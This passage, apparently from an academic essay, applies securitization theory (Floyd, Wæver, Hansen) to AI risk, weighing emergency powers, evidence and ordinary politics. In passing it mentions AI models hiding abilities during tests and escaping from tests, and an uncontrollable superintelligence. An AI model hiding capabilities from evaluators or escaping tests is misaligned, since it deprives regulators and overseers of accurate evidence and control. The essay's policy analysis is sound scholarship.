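Floyd later concluded that securitization theory's silence about whether threats are real is not neutral. Without considering that question, an analyst has no way to justify the harm that emergency measures do, so desecuritization always looks like the right choice. The silence also weakens critics of false alarms. In the interview, Floyd points out that officials who believe immigrants are dangerous won't change their minds because a scholar describes the side effects of security policy. They need evidence that immigrants pose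 no threat. Likewise, someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to care that emergency powers damage public debate.

Wæver answers by stressing the speaker's responsibility. As Hansen explains, he rejects any universal list of rules and doubts that the objective status of a threat could settle the matter. Each situation is unique, and whoever speaks of security has to choose and answer for the consequences. Wæver thinks this responsibility occasionally requires securitization "in order to block the worst".

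This prevents leaders from using a checklist to excuse their decisions, and it suits AI, where people have to act before the evidence is complete. But it gives outsiders little basis for criticizing a leader who chooses badly. A scientist who warns of extinction and a minister who wants to silence a company can both claim to be acting responsibly. Wæver also still has to rely on some facts, because nobody can prevent the worst outcome without some idea of what it is and how likely it is.

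Floyd answers by requiring a real threat and judging officials by the evidence available when they act. In a 2022 master's thesis, Nathalie Rataj objects that such judgements are highly uncertain because governments often can't know what an opponent is able or willing to do. AI makes this worse, since a model may hide an ability during a test and a rival state may keep its models secret. Experts also disagree about existential risk from AI, as the extinction statement and the review by Bareis and colleagues show, and with evidence this divided, Floyd's condition can't settle whether the threat is real.

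Treating AI as a security matter can still improve the debate about it. Someone who demands emergency powers has to say what the danger is, how probable it is and what evidence supports it, and others can then check the answer. Secrecy is therefore more harmful than it first appears, because when a government hides its evidence, others can't check whether its powers are justified.

### Ordinary politics, risk management or humanity's name

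Ordinary politics, which Wæver prefers, protects debate best and works when there is time to correct mistakes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to manage AI as a risk first and move it into ordinary politics later. They admit that this depends on trust between countries and on common standards, both of which are scarce between the United States and China. Managing AI as a risk can also make insecurity seem permanent. For the dangers AI has produced so far, such as models escaping from tests, the two approaches lead to much the same measures: compulsory safeguards, incident reports and liability.

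Securitization in humanity's name would suit a danger that no country could survive or handle alone, such as a superintelligent system that nobody could control, but it would need the United States and China to restrain themselves together. Floyd's theory would permit this if the evidence were strong enough. However, her later book *The Duty to Secure* (2024) calls even mandatory securitization a "necessary evil" and urges leaders to remove the sources of insecurity instead of responding to emergencies.

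A legislature could pass ordinary safety rules now and state in the same law what evidence would trigger emergency powers, who would check that evidence and when the powers would lapse. That would partly answer Loader, because people would settle the ethical questions before anyone panicked. Floyd has raised the possibility of turning her principles into law that courts could enforce.
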